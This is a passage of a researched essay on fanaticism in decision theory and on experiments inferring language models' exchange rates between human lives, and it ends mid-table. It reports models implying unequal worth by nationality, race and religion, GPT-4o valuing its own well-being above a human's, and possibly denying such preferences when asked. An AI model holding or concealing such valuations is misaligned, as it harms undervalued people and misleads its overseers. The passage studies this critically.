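Fanaticism is the view that a tiny enough chance of a good enough outcome can be better than any certain modest good. Beckstead and Thomas, who call it recklessness, show how hard it is to avoid. In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life, and the devil repeatedly offers ten times as many years for a 0.1% lower chance of getting them. After 50,000 trades, the person will almost certainly get no extra years.

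Their argument also works with lives saved. It starts with a plan that saves 1 million people for certain. Each step multiplies the number of people saved by 10 and the probability of saving them by 0.99. Each step looks excellent, since it gives up one percent of the chance to save ten times as many people. After 1,000 steps, the plan has about a one in 23,000 chance of saving 10<sup>1006</sup> people, and otherwise saves nobody.

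A judge can respond in three ways. It can accept every step and keep its preferences transitive, in which case it must prefer the final gamble to the certain rescue of a million people. It can refuse some step, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. Or it can accept every step and still prefer the certain rescue to the final gamble, which violates transitivity. The table shows what three value curves imply for a judge that maximizes expected value and takes one step at a time.

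| Value of saving *N* people | Steps accepted | Chance of success then | People saved if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| *N* | all 1,000 | 0.00004 | 10<sup>1006</sup> |
| log<sub>10</sub>(*N* + 1) | 93 | 0.39 | 10<sup>99</sup> |
| *N* / (*N* + 10 billion) | 6 | 0.94 | 10<sup>12</sup> |

The logarithmic judge looks moderate here only because each step multiplies the number by no more than 10. Since its curve has no ceiling, it would give up the million people for the same one-in-23,000 chance if success saved 10<sup>140,000</sup> people. In general, a judge that maximizes expected value avoids fanaticism only if its values have a ceiling. Without one, for any probability *p*, some outcome is more than 1/*p* times as good as the certain one, so a chance *p* of that outcome has the higher expected value.

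### The cost of refusing a trade

Beckstead and Thomas argue that turning down the seventh step has a troubling consequence, even though the plan already saves a trillion people. Suppose a judge thinks that a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people is at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any number, however large. Now suppose the original plan is changed so that, if the 10% chance comes up, a mechanism saves 10,000 people, except that one time in a hundred it malfunctions and saves 999. That seems much better. A further change raises the usual result to 100,000 and lowers the result of a malfunction to 998. After 1,000 such changes, the plan has a 9.9% chance of saving 10<sup>1003</sup> people and otherwise saves nobody. If every change was an improvement, the judge was wrong. If not, at some stage saving one extra person in a rare malfunction mattered more than saving ten times as many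 people in the far likelier case.

A ceiling also makes the value of a rescue depend on people whom the rescue can't affect. Suppose a judge values a world of *N* flourishing people at *N* / (*N* + 10 billion). It can save 1,000 people for certain or take a one-in-100-million chance of saving 10 trillion. If 10 billion other people are flourishing elsewhere, the certain rescue is about five times as good as the gamble. If 10<sup>15</sup> others are flourishing elsewhere, the gamble is about 99 times as good as the certain rescue, so the judge can't choose without estimating how many people live in distant galaxies.

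Saving the 1,000 people is also worth about 2.5 billion times less in the second case, which matters if the judge has to weigh the rescue against keeping a promise or anything else whose value stays the same. The logarithmic curve has a milder form of this problem, since the value falls by a factor of 100,000. As Beckstead and Thomas put it, greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people could hardly be trivial just because wonderful things once happened in remote galaxies. A judge could count only the people its choice affects, though they note that this idea also faces objections.

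A ceiling on value also doesn't rule out every strange long shot. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite exclude a conspiracy theory that an earlier generation hid a terrible past. If the past was good, the world is already so close to the ceiling that a modest benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. So it might be better to benefit only a few people if the theory is true than to benefit everyone if it is false.

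Another way to refuse is to ignore probabilities below some very small cut-off, or to use them only to break ties. A chance just below the cut-off of creating 10<sup>80</sup> lives would then be no better than a chance just above it of creating a single life, even if the two probabilities differed by only a few trillionths of a percent.

### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson thinks these problems with rejecting fanaticism are reason enough to accept it. He doesn't trust the intuition against it, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million.

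Wilkinson also argues that if saving 1,000 people for certain is better than a 90% chance of saving 2,000, then saving a million for certain should be better than a 90% chance of saving 2 million, because the choice has the same structure. A judge that puts a ceiling on value breaks this rule, because it can accept a gamble when the numbers are small and refuse the scaled-up version when they are huge. But Wilkinson's defence of the rule assumes that value adds up across lives, so it won't persuade anyone who already rejects proportional value.

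His most striking argument is about the Bronze Age civilisation of the Indus Valley. Suppose a judge refuses to give up saving 1,000 lives for certain in exchange for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number. The judge is also unsure how much value there was in the Indus Valley, which neither option can change. For any target total of value, the certain rescue can bring the world up to the target only if everything else falls short by no more than 1,000 lives' worth. The gamble can make up a much larger shortfall, but with only a one-in-a-billion chance.

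If the uncertainty is wide enough and the prize is large enough, the gamble gives a better chance of reaching any given target, so the judge should prefer it. Yet the judge also knows that it would go back to refusing the gamble whatever archaeologists found out about the Indus Valley. Wilkinson finds this deeply irrational.

The uncertainty has to be enormous for this to work. One distribution that is wide enough spreads half its probability over a range of 2 trillion lives, and nobody is that unsure about a Bronze Age civilisation. Wilkinson cites an argument by Christian Tarsney that uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets could have the same effect. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) also argues more generally that rejecting fanaticism in every case conflicts with three principles: preferences are never cyclical, a minimal form of dominance holds, and any outcome could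 be better or worse.

Fanatics also have a similar problem. Beckstead and Thomas consider two independent gambles, each with an endless list of ever larger and less likely prizes, as in the St. Petersburg game. Whatever finite prize one gamble pays, a fanatic would rather have the other, unplayed gamble. The fanatic knows this in advance, but the gambles are identical, so neither can be better. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) makes this kind of objection, arguing that the general principles behind the Indus Valley argument and the argument from distant people conflict with fanaticism itself.

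Fanaticism also leads to an obsession with infinite value. If any guaranteed finite good is worse than a tiny chance of some larger finite good, it must also be worse than the same chance of an infinite good. Beckstead and Thomas describe a civilisation that could build a utopia but instead spends nearly everything on research into infinite value, because it can never be completely certain that the research will fail.

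It is natural to respond to all this by spreading one's confidence over several theories. Beckstead and Thomas show that this can make fanaticism harder to escape. Suppose each theory, and the judge itself, maximizes the expectation of some utility function, and the judge prefers whatever at least one theory favours and none opposes. The judge's utilities must then be a weighted sum:

u = α<sub>1</sub>u<sub>1</sub> + α<sub>2</sub>u<sub>2</sub> + … + α<sub>n</sub>u<sub>n</sub>

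Because every theory gets a positive weight, the weighted sum has no upper limit on value if even one theory has none. The judge is then a fanatic, however little confidence it has in that theory. It could avoid this by following only the theory it finds most credible. Beckstead and Thomas leave the paradox open. They aren't inclined to give up transitivity, but they think it fair for readers to take giving it up more seriously than they do.

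### What a judge must not do on any of these views

All the positions support dominance when one plan cures everyone that another does and some others as well, without making anyone worse off. The gain to those others gives even Taurek a reason to choose the larger plan. That reason depends on the larger group containing the smaller one. If the choice were between 9 billion people and 10 billion different people, Taurek would toss a coin, though he wouldn't favour the 9 billion for being fewer.

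Under risk, too, a judge must not prefer one gamble to another that turns out at least as well whatever happens, and better in some cases. Fanaticism conflicts with principles of this kind only when a gamble has infinitely many possible prizes, so the rule is safe to apply to gambles with finitely many outcomes. None of the positions gives a judge a reason to change its answer when the same facts are worded differently.

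Circular preferences and exchange rates that fail to multiply are less clearly mistakes, because limited aggregation permits some of them. But this excuses a judge only if its circular preferences can be shown to occur where the theory predicts them, between harms of very different seriousness. Nearly flat ratings are not always a mistake either. A judge with a low ceiling on value might rate both 1 million cures and 10 billion cures at 45 out of 50, because the difference disappears in rounding. But if the million patients are among the 10 billion and neither plan makes anyone worse off, it should still choose the larger plan every time.

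## What do models' choices imply about exchange rates between lives?

None of the philosophical positions above justifies counting one patient as ten because of where that patient was born. But in 2025 Mazeika and colleagues reported that the choices of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, seemed to imply that 1 Japanese life was worth about 10 American lives. The researchers inferred this rate from a large set of simple choices rather than asking GPT-4o for it, so its meaning depends on their method. The method matters most for numbers of lives far larger than those in the experiment.

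### From A or B to a rate

The experiment starts with a list of goods, such as lives saved in different countries, and a list of quantities. Each combination of a good and a quantity is one outcome, such as 600 Christians surviving a terminal illness. The model must choose one of two outcomes, and each pair is presented in both orders. The researchers ask most questions ten times.

Even 150 outcomes make 11,175 pairs, and asking about all of them would take many queries. So the researchers start with a random selection of pairs, estimate the utilities, and then ask mainly about pairs whose estimated utilities are close and whose outcomes have had few comparisons so far.

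They turn choices into utilities with the formula given earlier, which comes from a Thurstonian model. In this model, each outcome's utility is a random draw from a bell curve, and the language model picks the outcome with the higher draw. If both curves have a standard deviation of 1, a gap of 1 between their means gives a 76% chance of picking the outcome with the higher mean, and a gap of 3 gives 98%. They fit the model by working backwards from the observed percentages to the gaps.

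Mazeika and colleagues then fit the logarithmic curve given earlier, a ln(N) + b, to the utilities of each good. Since ln(1) is 0, b is the utility of saving one person. The slope is a, so each tenfold increase in the number saved adds about 2.3a to the utility. They drop any good whose curve has a mean squared error above 0.05, so the published rates cover only goods that a logarithm fits well.

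The two curves determine the exchange rate. If both have slope a, one X is worth exp((b<sub>X</sub> − b<sub>Y</sub>)/a) units of Y at every scale.

This method gave exchange rates for GPT-4o of about 10 American lives to 1 Japanese life and about 10 Christian lives to 1 atheist life. GPT-4o ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China well above lives in the United States. In another experiment, which compared years of healthy life for particular individuals, GPT-4o appeared to value its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and the well-being of other AI systems above that of some humans. Mazeika and colleagues add that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people if asked directly.

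The paper doesn't list the quantities it used. A published example compares 600 Christians with 500 Muslims. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, which applied the same method to seven newer models, gives examples of 1 to 1,000 people and 1 to 60 animals. Probably none of these models had to choose between millions of lives.

One of the six tests of coherence was whether exchange rates multiply consistently. Rates from this method always pass it, because they all come from one set of fitted utilities. If a model's own trade-offs didn't multiply consistently, the utilities would fit its choices less well, but the rates would still look consistent.

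### A small preference can produce a large rate

A rate of 10 could come from a strong preference for Japanese people, or from a weak preference combined with a weak response to the number of lives.

Suppose two judges both prefer saving one Japanese person to saving one American by 0.5 units of utility. The first has a slope of 1, so its rate is exp(0.5), or about 1.6 American lives per Japanese life. The second has a slope of 0.2, so its rate is exp(2.5), or about 12. The second judge's rate is higher because each additional life adds less utility, not because it cares more about nationality.

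A large exchange rate can therefore be a symptom of scope insensitivity, which training a model to ignore nationality would not fix. Such training would bring the second judge's rate down to 1, but the judge would still barely distinguish 1,000 lives from 10,000. Publishing a and b for each good, as well as the rate, would help to tell the two cases apart, though noise in the choices complicates even that.

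### What the curve implies for a billion lives

How fast the rate drifts when the slopes differ depends on their ratio. Setting the two utilities equal gives

a<sub>X</sub> ln(N<sub>X</sub>) + b<sub>X</sub> = a<sub>Y</sub> ln(N<sub>Y</sub>) + b<sub>Y</sub>

and solving for the number of Y gives

N<sub>Y</sub> = exp((b<sub>X</sub> − b<sub>Y</sub>)/a<sub>Y</sub>) × N<sub>X</sub><sup>a<sub>X</sub>/a<sub>Y</sub></sup>

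The ratio of the slopes is now an exponent. If it is exactly 1, doubling the number of X doubles the number of Y that matches it, but if it is even slightly above 1, each X is worth more and more Y as the numbers grow.

The table below shows how many Y each X is worth at larger scales, for three invented pairs of slopes. It assumes that one X is worth one Y when only one life is at stake.

| Number of X saved | Slopes 1 and 0.95 | Slopes 1 and 0.8 | Slopes 1 and 0.5 |
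|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 5.6 | 1,000 |
| 1 billion | 3.0 | 178 | 1 billion |

The exchange rates in the middle column would seem fairly harmless to a researcher who tested only up to 10 lives, but at a billion lives the same curves imply that one person is worth 178 others.

Slopes seem to differ slightly in practice. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* lists the three highest and three lowest outcomes for each model. For DeepSeek V3.2, saving one Christian is among the three lowest, at −2.57, and saving one Buddhist is not. Yet saving 1,000 Christians is the highest, at 2.49, above saving 1,000 Buddhists. So the model's preference between the two religions reverses between 1 and 1,000 lives. The listed values imply that the Christian slope is on average at least 6% steeper, which is close to the first column of the table. Estimation error could produce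 a gap that small, but extrapolating to a billion lives would multiply the error too.

Mazeika and colleagues report only one rate for each pair of goods, so readers can't see whether the rate changes. The cut-off of 0.05 is also imprecise, since it allows a typical error of about 0.22 in utility. On a curve as steep as DeepSeek V3.2's for Christian lives (a slope of about 0.73), that is equivalent to an error of roughly a third in the number of lives.

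Comparisons between species show how unstable the extrapolation can be. Five of the seven models rated saving 60 animals of some species, such as giraffes or orcas, above saving one human. Qwen3.6 Plus, one of the other two, gave one human a utility of 2.15, and gave 1, 2 and 60 cockroaches utilities of −2.49, −2.13 and −1.94. A logarithmic curve through the first two cockroach values implies that it would treat about 7,600 cockroaches as equal to one human. A curve through the first and last values gives about a quadrillion. The best fit to all three gives nearly 10<sup>18</sup>, and its average squared error is only about 0.014, so it would easily pass the 0.05 cut-off.

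Qwen3.6 Plus presumably has no view about a quadrillion cockroaches, but an optimizer that used a fitted curve to score its plans would still get a value for them from the curve.

### A logarithm, or only noise?

A logarithmic curve resembles the diminishing view in population ethics, but the choices don't establish that a model values lives this way. A judge that values lives in strict proportion to their number could make almost the same choices.

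Suppose one judge values 100 lives at exactly 100 times one life, but its estimates are noisy, with a spread equal to 30% of the number of lives saved. A second judge values lives by the logarithm of their number, and its estimates have a constant spread of 0.3. The table shows how often each judge would pick the larger of two groups.

| Larger group ÷ smaller group | Proportional value, growing noise | Logarithmic value, constant noise |
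|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 59% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 82% | 83% |
| 2 | 93% | 95% |
| 10 | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

We can't reliably tell these two judges apart from ten or twenty answers per pair. For both of them, only the ratio between the groups matters, so choosing between 200 lives and 100 is as easy as choosing between 2,000 and 1,000. Mazeika and colleagues' model gives each outcome its own spread, so it can represent either judge. A logarithm's close fit is therefore weaker evidence of diminishing value than it seems. Yet the two judges disagree enormously at large scales, like the earlier pair who considered a gamble on 10 billion cures.

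The size of a unit of utility also depends on the other outcomes on the list. A gap of 0.5 with spreads of 0.15 and a gap of 3 with spreads of 0.9 both predict that a model will pick the better outcome 99% of the time. In the rankings in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, MiMo V2.5 Pro gains 0.52 units of utility when the number of humans saved rises from 1 to 60 and the alternatives are animals. When the alternatives are people of other nationalities, going from 1 American to 60 people from the Democratic Republic of the Congo adds 3.1 units. Some of the larger gain is a preference between nationalities, but the two scales may also have different units. If they do, neither figure shows how much better it is to save 60 people than 1.

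This problem affects the exchange rates between lives less than it affects the curvature, at least within the tested range. The researchers infer the rates from the point at which a model is evenly split, and an even split means equal utility whatever the spreads are. To separate value from noise, a researcher would need to offer the model gambles. Mazeika and colleagues did test gambles, but in a separate experiment, and they did not use them to check the curves for lives.

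Models still seem to prefer saving more lives to saving fewer of the same kind. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* found an almost perfect rank correlation, 0.9998 on average, between fitted utility and the number saved within one nationality, religion or species. When a reader reran the original code for *Utility Engineering*, the fitted utilities sometimes ranked receiving $600,000 above receiving $800,000. Mazeika answered that this was noise from asking about only some of the pairs, and that asking about all of them often put the sums in the right order. His explanation is plausible because the reader had not seen a model choose the smaller sum in a direct comparison.

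### Averaging over the two orders

Models sometimes pick whichever outcome comes first, or whichever comes second. Mazeika and colleagues think this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever was labeled option A. With $10,000 it always picked the money, and with $1,000 it always picked the car. Averaging over the two orders turns "always A" into a 50% preference for each outcome, and they found that this made the utilities much better at predicting held-out choices.

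The car example supports their reading but also shows how wide the zone of indifference might be. From those three prices, we know only that GPT-4o becomes indifferent between the options at some price between $1,000 and $10,000. A zone that wide could include a tenfold exchange rate between lives.

Averaging can also hide a real preference. Suppose a model would pick the better outcome 84% of the time if it had no habit of picking A, but it has a habit three times as strong as that preference. It will pick A almost always when A is better, and about 98% of the time when A is worse. Averaged over both orders, it picks the better outcome 51% of the time, which looks like indifference. The preference becomes visible only when the stakes are high enough to overcome the habit, so moderate differences in number seem to have no effect and large differences seem to have a sudden effect.

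A further reason for caution is that models' choices can depend on the order of the options. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two wrongs was morally worse, such as an act of cruelty or an act of disloyalty. They tested six levels of severity and presented each pair in both orders. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and severity, changing the order changed either the model's ranking of the wrongs or the way its choices failed to form a ranking. In one case, it almost completely reversed Grok's ranking.

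After Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over severities and orders, four of the five models had a single consistent ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the 12 separate sets of choices that went into it. A good fit after averaging is therefore weak evidence that a model had those preferences beforehand. The experiment doesn't show that the exchange rates are artefacts, because it involved no quantities and averaged over different examples of each wrong as well as over orders. Fitting each order separately and comparing the two rates would be a simple way to check.

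### When the options state who dies

In the original question, the model picks which of two states of the world it would prefer. If option A is that 600 Christians survive an illness and option B is that 500 Muslims do, the question doesn't specify what happens to the Muslims under A. A model could treat the options as two pieces of news and pick the better news.

The distinction matters because news also implies other facts. News that an American has recovered from malaria is partly bad, because it implies that an American had malaria, which is rare. Someone who would rather hear about a recovery in Nigeria needn't think that Nigerian lives are worth more.

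The reader who reran the code tested this by specifying in each option what happens to both groups. In option A, the 600 Christians now survive and the 500 Muslims die, and in option B the reverse happens. The table shows how many lives from the reference group GPT-4o treated as equal to one life from each of the other groups.

| One life from this group | Reference group | Original question | With deaths stated |
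|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian | Japanese | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| American | Japanese | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Muslim | Atheist | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Christian | Atheist | 0.17 | 0.73 |

The rate fell from about 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7, and from about 5.9 Christian lives per atheist life to 1.4, though the order of the groups stayed the same. The reader wasn't sure that the 1.4 figure differed from 1 by more than the noise in the method.

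The wording may have had such a large effect because mentioning the deaths made the model respond more strongly to the numbers. If only the slope rose and each preference between groups stayed the same, the logarithms of all the rates would shrink by the same factor. For the two nationalities, they shrank by similar factors, both between three and four. For the religions, the logarithm of the Christian rate shrank by a factor of more than five and that of the Muslim rate by less than two. A stronger response to the numbers might therefore explain the change for nationalities, but it can't fully explain the change for religions. Weaker preferences between groups would explain the nationality figures equally well.

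Mazeika defended the original question in an online reply. He wrote that he and his colleagues had meant the model to compare two states of the world against an assumed background, and that stating the deaths changes the states being compared, so the utilities needn't be the same. He also said they had got very similar results when they added that the patients "would otherwise die", and that terminal illness, unlike malaria, is common everywhere. The critic replied that the published analysis appeared to use the data without those extra words, and that malaria was only a clearer example of a problem that affects any such question.

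Both could be partly right, but neither possibility supports the headline claim. If the two wordings describe the same choice, GPT-4o is inconsistent, because it should give equivalent descriptions the same answer. If they describe different choices, the original rates measure reactions to news, and it is misleading to say that GPT-4o would trade 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life. Mazeika accepted that the models have no single utility function across all settings.

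Mazeika and colleagues had also translated the questions into six languages, added typing errors, renamed the options and put the questions after long stretches of computer code. The resulting utilities were highly correlated. But a correlation can stay high while exchange rates change a lot, because it mostly reflects large differences between outcomes, such as that between an asteroid strike and a $10 gift, and ignores changes in overall scale. An exchange rate depends on small differences between similar outcomes, divided by a slope.

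### Does reasoning remove the differences?

In the same reply, Mazeika wrote that letting a model reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to 1, and that he and his colleagues would soon add this result to the paper. He compared the answers given without and with reasoning to fast and slow thinking in people. They have since added an appendix on order effects, but the paper still contains no result on reasoning and exchange rates.

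The claim is believable, since writing out the reasoning can make it explicit that the options differ only in nationality and number, and that the model has no good reason to count nationality. If the claim held up, it would be one of the most useful results in this area, because it would mean that the worst rates come from answers given without written reasoning. But there are no published figures yet, so nobody can say how close to 1 the rates came or for which models.

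It is also unclear whether reasoning would help at much larger scales. A model can easily disregard nationality once its reasoning identifies it as a factor. But deciding how much better it is to cure 10 billion people than 1,000 requires a view about value, and philosophers still disagree about that after decades of reasoning. And an optimizer that has to score millions of plans might use a judge without reasoning because it takes less compute.

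### Newer models

A rerun of the method later in 2025 compared how models from several companies weighed lives by race, sex and immigration status. GPT-5's choices implied nearly equal values for all racial groups except white people, whose lives counted for about one-twentieth as much as the others. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices implied that a white life was worth about one-eighth of a Black life and one-eighteenth of a South Asian life. Grok 4 Fast weighed lives almost equally across both race and sex. Every other model's choices favored saving women over men, and GPT-5 Mini's implied that a woman's life was worth more than four times a man's.

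Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" as the most valuable group and "illegal aliens" as the second least valuable. The two terms refer to the same people, so the rankings are incoherent under any theory of value. The model seems to have responded to the tone of the words, and tone could also explain the exchange rates for other groups.

In Haiku's choices, officers of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, had the lowest value, and one undocumented immigrant was worth roughly 7,000 of them. If the rerun used quantities of up to about 1,000, like the published examples, the model never compared one person with 7,000, and this rate is itself an extrapolation. The rerun's questions were also much like the original's, so the doubts about news and unstated deaths apply to it too.

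The seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* are newer still, and their rankings of countries have a similar pattern. For every model, the three highest-ranked outcomes save 60 people from countries such as Ethiopia, Bangladesh and Yemen, while the three lowest save one person from countries such as Russia, Saudi Arabia and Norway. This pattern may partly reflect concern for the worse off, which several theories of value allow. It may also reflect an assumption that a patient in Norway would have got good treatment anyway. Neither explanation fits a preference for undocumented immigrants over illegal aliens, so we shouldn't expect one cause to explain all the rates.

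### Preferences that do not motivate

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested whether these exchange rates affect anything a model does besides answering such questions. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a supposed competition. The prompt said that if the model's text won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving 1,000 people of a certain religion. For each task, the model wrote one text for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. A panel of three other models then picked the better text without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

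Excluding ties, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. No combination of model and task showed a reliable effect. A wider gap in utility didn't reliably raise the win rate, and texts written to save 1,000 lives were no better than texts written for no stated reward. The essays were no different when the models could reason first.

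The experiment could have detected an effect if there had been one. Texts written under a prompt urging great effort won 76.8% of the time. Texts written when the promised outcome was harmful won only 40.5% of the time against texts with no promised outcome, so the models did respond somewhat to what the sponsor would fund. But a model may not have believed that an essay would save anybody, and a person who doubted the offer wouldn't have worked harder either. More than half of the 8,400 comparisons also ended in ties.

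The paper concludes that preferences from forced choices aren't desires that drive behaviour, and so aren't necessarily a safety concern. That is reassuring about a model that acts for itself, at least in tasks like these, but much less reassuring about a model used as a judge. An optimizer uses only the judge's answers, so a bad exchange rate would affect the chosen plan even if the judge never tried to bring that plan about.

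The evidence on advice, which is closer to judging than essay writing is, points the other way. The paper cites an experiment by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did predict their advice about donations, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

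## Do models' ratings, payments and votes respond to quantity?

Researchers can ask a model for a rating or a dollar value, or have it vote on a policy at different prices, instead of inferring amounts from its choices between lives. Models' answers change with quantity in some of these formats and hardly at all in others, sometimes even when the model is the same.

An early informal test used GPT-3.5, one of the models behind the first version of ChatGPT. The tester described a problem that cost some percentage of a company's employees one working day a week, and asked what share of revenue the company should spend to solve it. Whenever the problem affected more than 25% of the workforce, the model gave the same answer. It also gave almost the same answers when the affected employees couldn't work at all, about five times the loss. Asking for its reasoning first did not help. But when the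 tester put all the questions in a single chat, so the model could see its earlier answers, the insensitivity disappeared. The test covered only one old model, but more careful experiments on newer models have found much the same pattern.

### Rating small sums of money

The most detailed of these experiments is the one by Marks and Vollberg, who borrowed their task from research on people. The model reads that it will win, say, £5 if it picks the right one of two shapes, and rates from −50 to +50 how winning would feel. There were 20 amounts between 20 pence and £12, each as a gain and as a loss. Each of the nine models rated every outcome twice, and the researchers repeated the whole procedure 30 times. To the ratings of gains they fitted the curve

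v(x) = βx<sup>ρ</sup>

where β is the rating for £1 and ρ is the curvature exponent. Losses had a β and a ρ of their own.

The rating scale's upper limit may explain some of the low exponents for separate ratings (0.01 to 0.37), but not Claude Sonnet 4.5's. GPT-4o mini's fitted curve already gives a rating of about 46 for winning 20 pence, which leaves almost no room for £12 to rate higher. Gemini 3 Flash rated every gain from £6 upwards at about 50. Both models might have looked more sensitive on a scale without an upper limit, but Marks and Vollberg say they have not tested this. Claude Sonnet 4.5's fitted ratings rise only from 24 for 20 pence to 27 for £12, which leaves nearly half of the positive scale unused.

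Eight of the nine models also rated gains more strongly than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, rated large gains at about +50 and large losses at about −25. A judge that added up such ratings would approve of taking £12 from one person to give it to another. People who did the same task rated gains and losses about equally, and people usually weigh losses more heavily than gains when they make choices.

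### How one model can look blind to quantity or proportional

Two of the models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 nano, also rated the amounts in two other formats. In one, the model still rated one amount at a time but could see its earlier answers. In the other, it rated all the amounts in a single numbered list. The table shows the ratings that the fitted curves imply for gains.

| Model | What the model could see | 20 pence | £1 | £12 |
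|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | one amount | 13 | 18 | 30 |
| Kimi K2.5 | its earlier ratings | 4.5 | 11 | 44 |
| Kimi K2.5 | all the amounts | 1 | 4.6 | 50 |
| GPT-5 nano | one amount | 21 | 27 | 40 |
| GPT-5 nano | its earlier ratings | 12 | 21 | 48 |
| GPT-5 nano | all the amounts | 0.3 | 1.6 | 18 |

A model that sees only "£1" can't tell what the ends of the scale stand for. Winning money is good, so it gives a fairly high rating, and a slightly higher one for £12. When it sees the full list, it can rate each amount relative to the others. People show a similar difference between separate and joint evaluation.

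Kimi K2.5 seems to have spread its ratings over the whole scale, giving the largest gain about 50 and the others proportionally lower ratings. In 25 of the 30 repetitions, GPT-5 nano copied the amount, rounded to a whole number, so it gave £12 a rating of 12. Both rules produce exponents close to 1 (0.87 to 0.98 across the two models), but a model can follow either one without judging how much better it is to win £12 than £1. The high exponents therefore show that the models can rate in proportion to a number they are given, but are weak evidence that they value money in proportion to its amount.

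The list format may have encouraged the models to spread their ratings out, since they had to answer with only a column of whole numbers. The middle format kept the one-at-a-time questions and still raised the exponents from between 0.16 and 0.20 to between 0.34 and 0.56, so comparison has some effect apart from the list format. The results varied a lot between repetitions. In some, the ratings followed nearly a straight line, and in others they jumped almost at once to a high level and stayed there. One likely reason is that a model that gives a high rating early has little room to go higher when a larger amount comes up.

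Marks and Vollberg found the same pattern when they used stocks instead of shapes. They told the model that a stock had moved by 0.2% to 12% and asked it to rate how it would feel to find that it owned some. The exponents were 0.26 to 0.43 when the model rated each move separately, 0.52 to 0.68 when it could see its earlier ratings, and 0.98 to 0.99 when it saw the full list.

It would be natural to conclude that a judge should always see the outcomes side by side. For a sixtyfold range of money this works well. But suppose a judge followed Kimi K2.5's apparent rule with a list of plans, the largest of which cures 10 billion people. That plan would get 50, and every plan that cures fewer than 100 million would round down to 0, so the judge couldn't tell 1,000 cures from 50 million. Ratings from different lists would also not be comparable, because adding a plan ten times as large would cut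 all the other ratings to a tenth. (Nobody has tested this, and a model might well change its rule when the range is so wide.)

### Choices that do not follow the ratings

Most of the same models responded very well to quantity when choosing between a gamble and a guaranteed amount. GPT-5 nano took the gamble 99.9% of the time when its expected value was higher than the guaranteed amount, and 0.2% of the time when it was lower. Six other models also usually chose the option with the higher expected value, though two of them were much less reliable. The exceptions were GPT-4o mini, which took more than half of the gambles with the lower expected value, and Llama 4 Maverick, which rarely gambled.

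GPT-5 nano's choices were very different from those its separate ratings implied. It rated a gain of 20 pence at about 21 and a gain of £12 at about 40. By those ratings, a 50% chance of £12 would be worth about 20, so it should have preferred a guaranteed 20 pence. But it nearly always took such a gamble unless the guaranteed amount was £6 or more.

For money, then, flat ratings are weak evidence of what a model would choose. But a model can calculate the answer to a gamble with small sums, and many models have surely learned how. To calculate how 10 billion cures compare with 1,000, a model acting as a judge needs a view about how value grows with the number of cures, so good choices over money don't show that it would choose well between cures.

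### Voting on a water-quality tax

Alexander and Kling tested how models value goods that people don't buy in shops. They gave six models, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, a published survey on cleaner rivers in the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee basins. The survey grades water from Level 1, its natural state, to Level 6, extreme degradation. In each question, the model had to vote yes or no on a policy that would improve the water in some area and require the household to pay a tax every year for five years.

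The model was advising a family of four rather than answering for itself. It is a mistake to advise a family to pay less for a policy that delivers strictly more, even though a person might reasonably care about the first clean river and not about the second.

Each model voted ten times on every combination of three improvements, three areas, ten tax levels from $20 to $3,000 a year and three household incomes, for a total of 16,200 votes across all models. Alexander and Kling defined a policy's value as the lowest tax at which fewer than half of the votes were yes.

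A model's votes can't be used to estimate how much it values a policy if they don't depend on the price, and two of the models failed this first test. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes all 600 times in the first round, even when a household earning $75,000 would have paid $15,000 over the five years. GPT-4o mini still voted yes 87% of the time at the highest tax. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to the price when the policy would clean a distant watershed, but voted yes almost regardless of price when it would clean the household's own. Only the two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, had clear demand curves, voting yes 0% and 8% of the time, respectively, at $3,000.

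Two tests concerned quantity directly. One policy raised all water below Level 3 up to Level 3, and another raised all water below Level 2 up to Level 2, the higher standard. The second policy does everything the first does and more, so by dominance it should be worth at least as much. The models broke this rule only once, by an amount small enough to be due to chance.

The other test compared the household's own watershed with the whole study region, which contains that watershed and is about 25 times as large. The two newest models passed every comparison that could be scored. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the region below the watershed in five of eight comparisons between them, four of which were at the lowest income. In the clearest failure, Claude Sonnet 4.5's votes implied that a household earning $35,000 should pay up to $1,620 a year for its own watershed and $919 for the whole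 region. GPT-4o's failures were small enough to be noise.

The models did better on tests that varied the good's distance or the household's income. They never valued a distant watershed above the household's own in 33 scored comparisons, and the values they gave never fell as income rose in 69 comparisons.

### Twenty-five times the area for about the same price

A model passes the region test as long as its value doesn't fall when the area grows 25-fold. The test sets no standard for how much the value should rise. Alexander and Kling also fitted smooth curves to the votes, and these curves give a dollar value for most policies at an income of $75,000. The table shows the value of the whole region divided by the value of the household's own watershed, along with the same ratio for the people in the original survey.

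| | One level cleaner | Level 3 or better | Level 2 or better |
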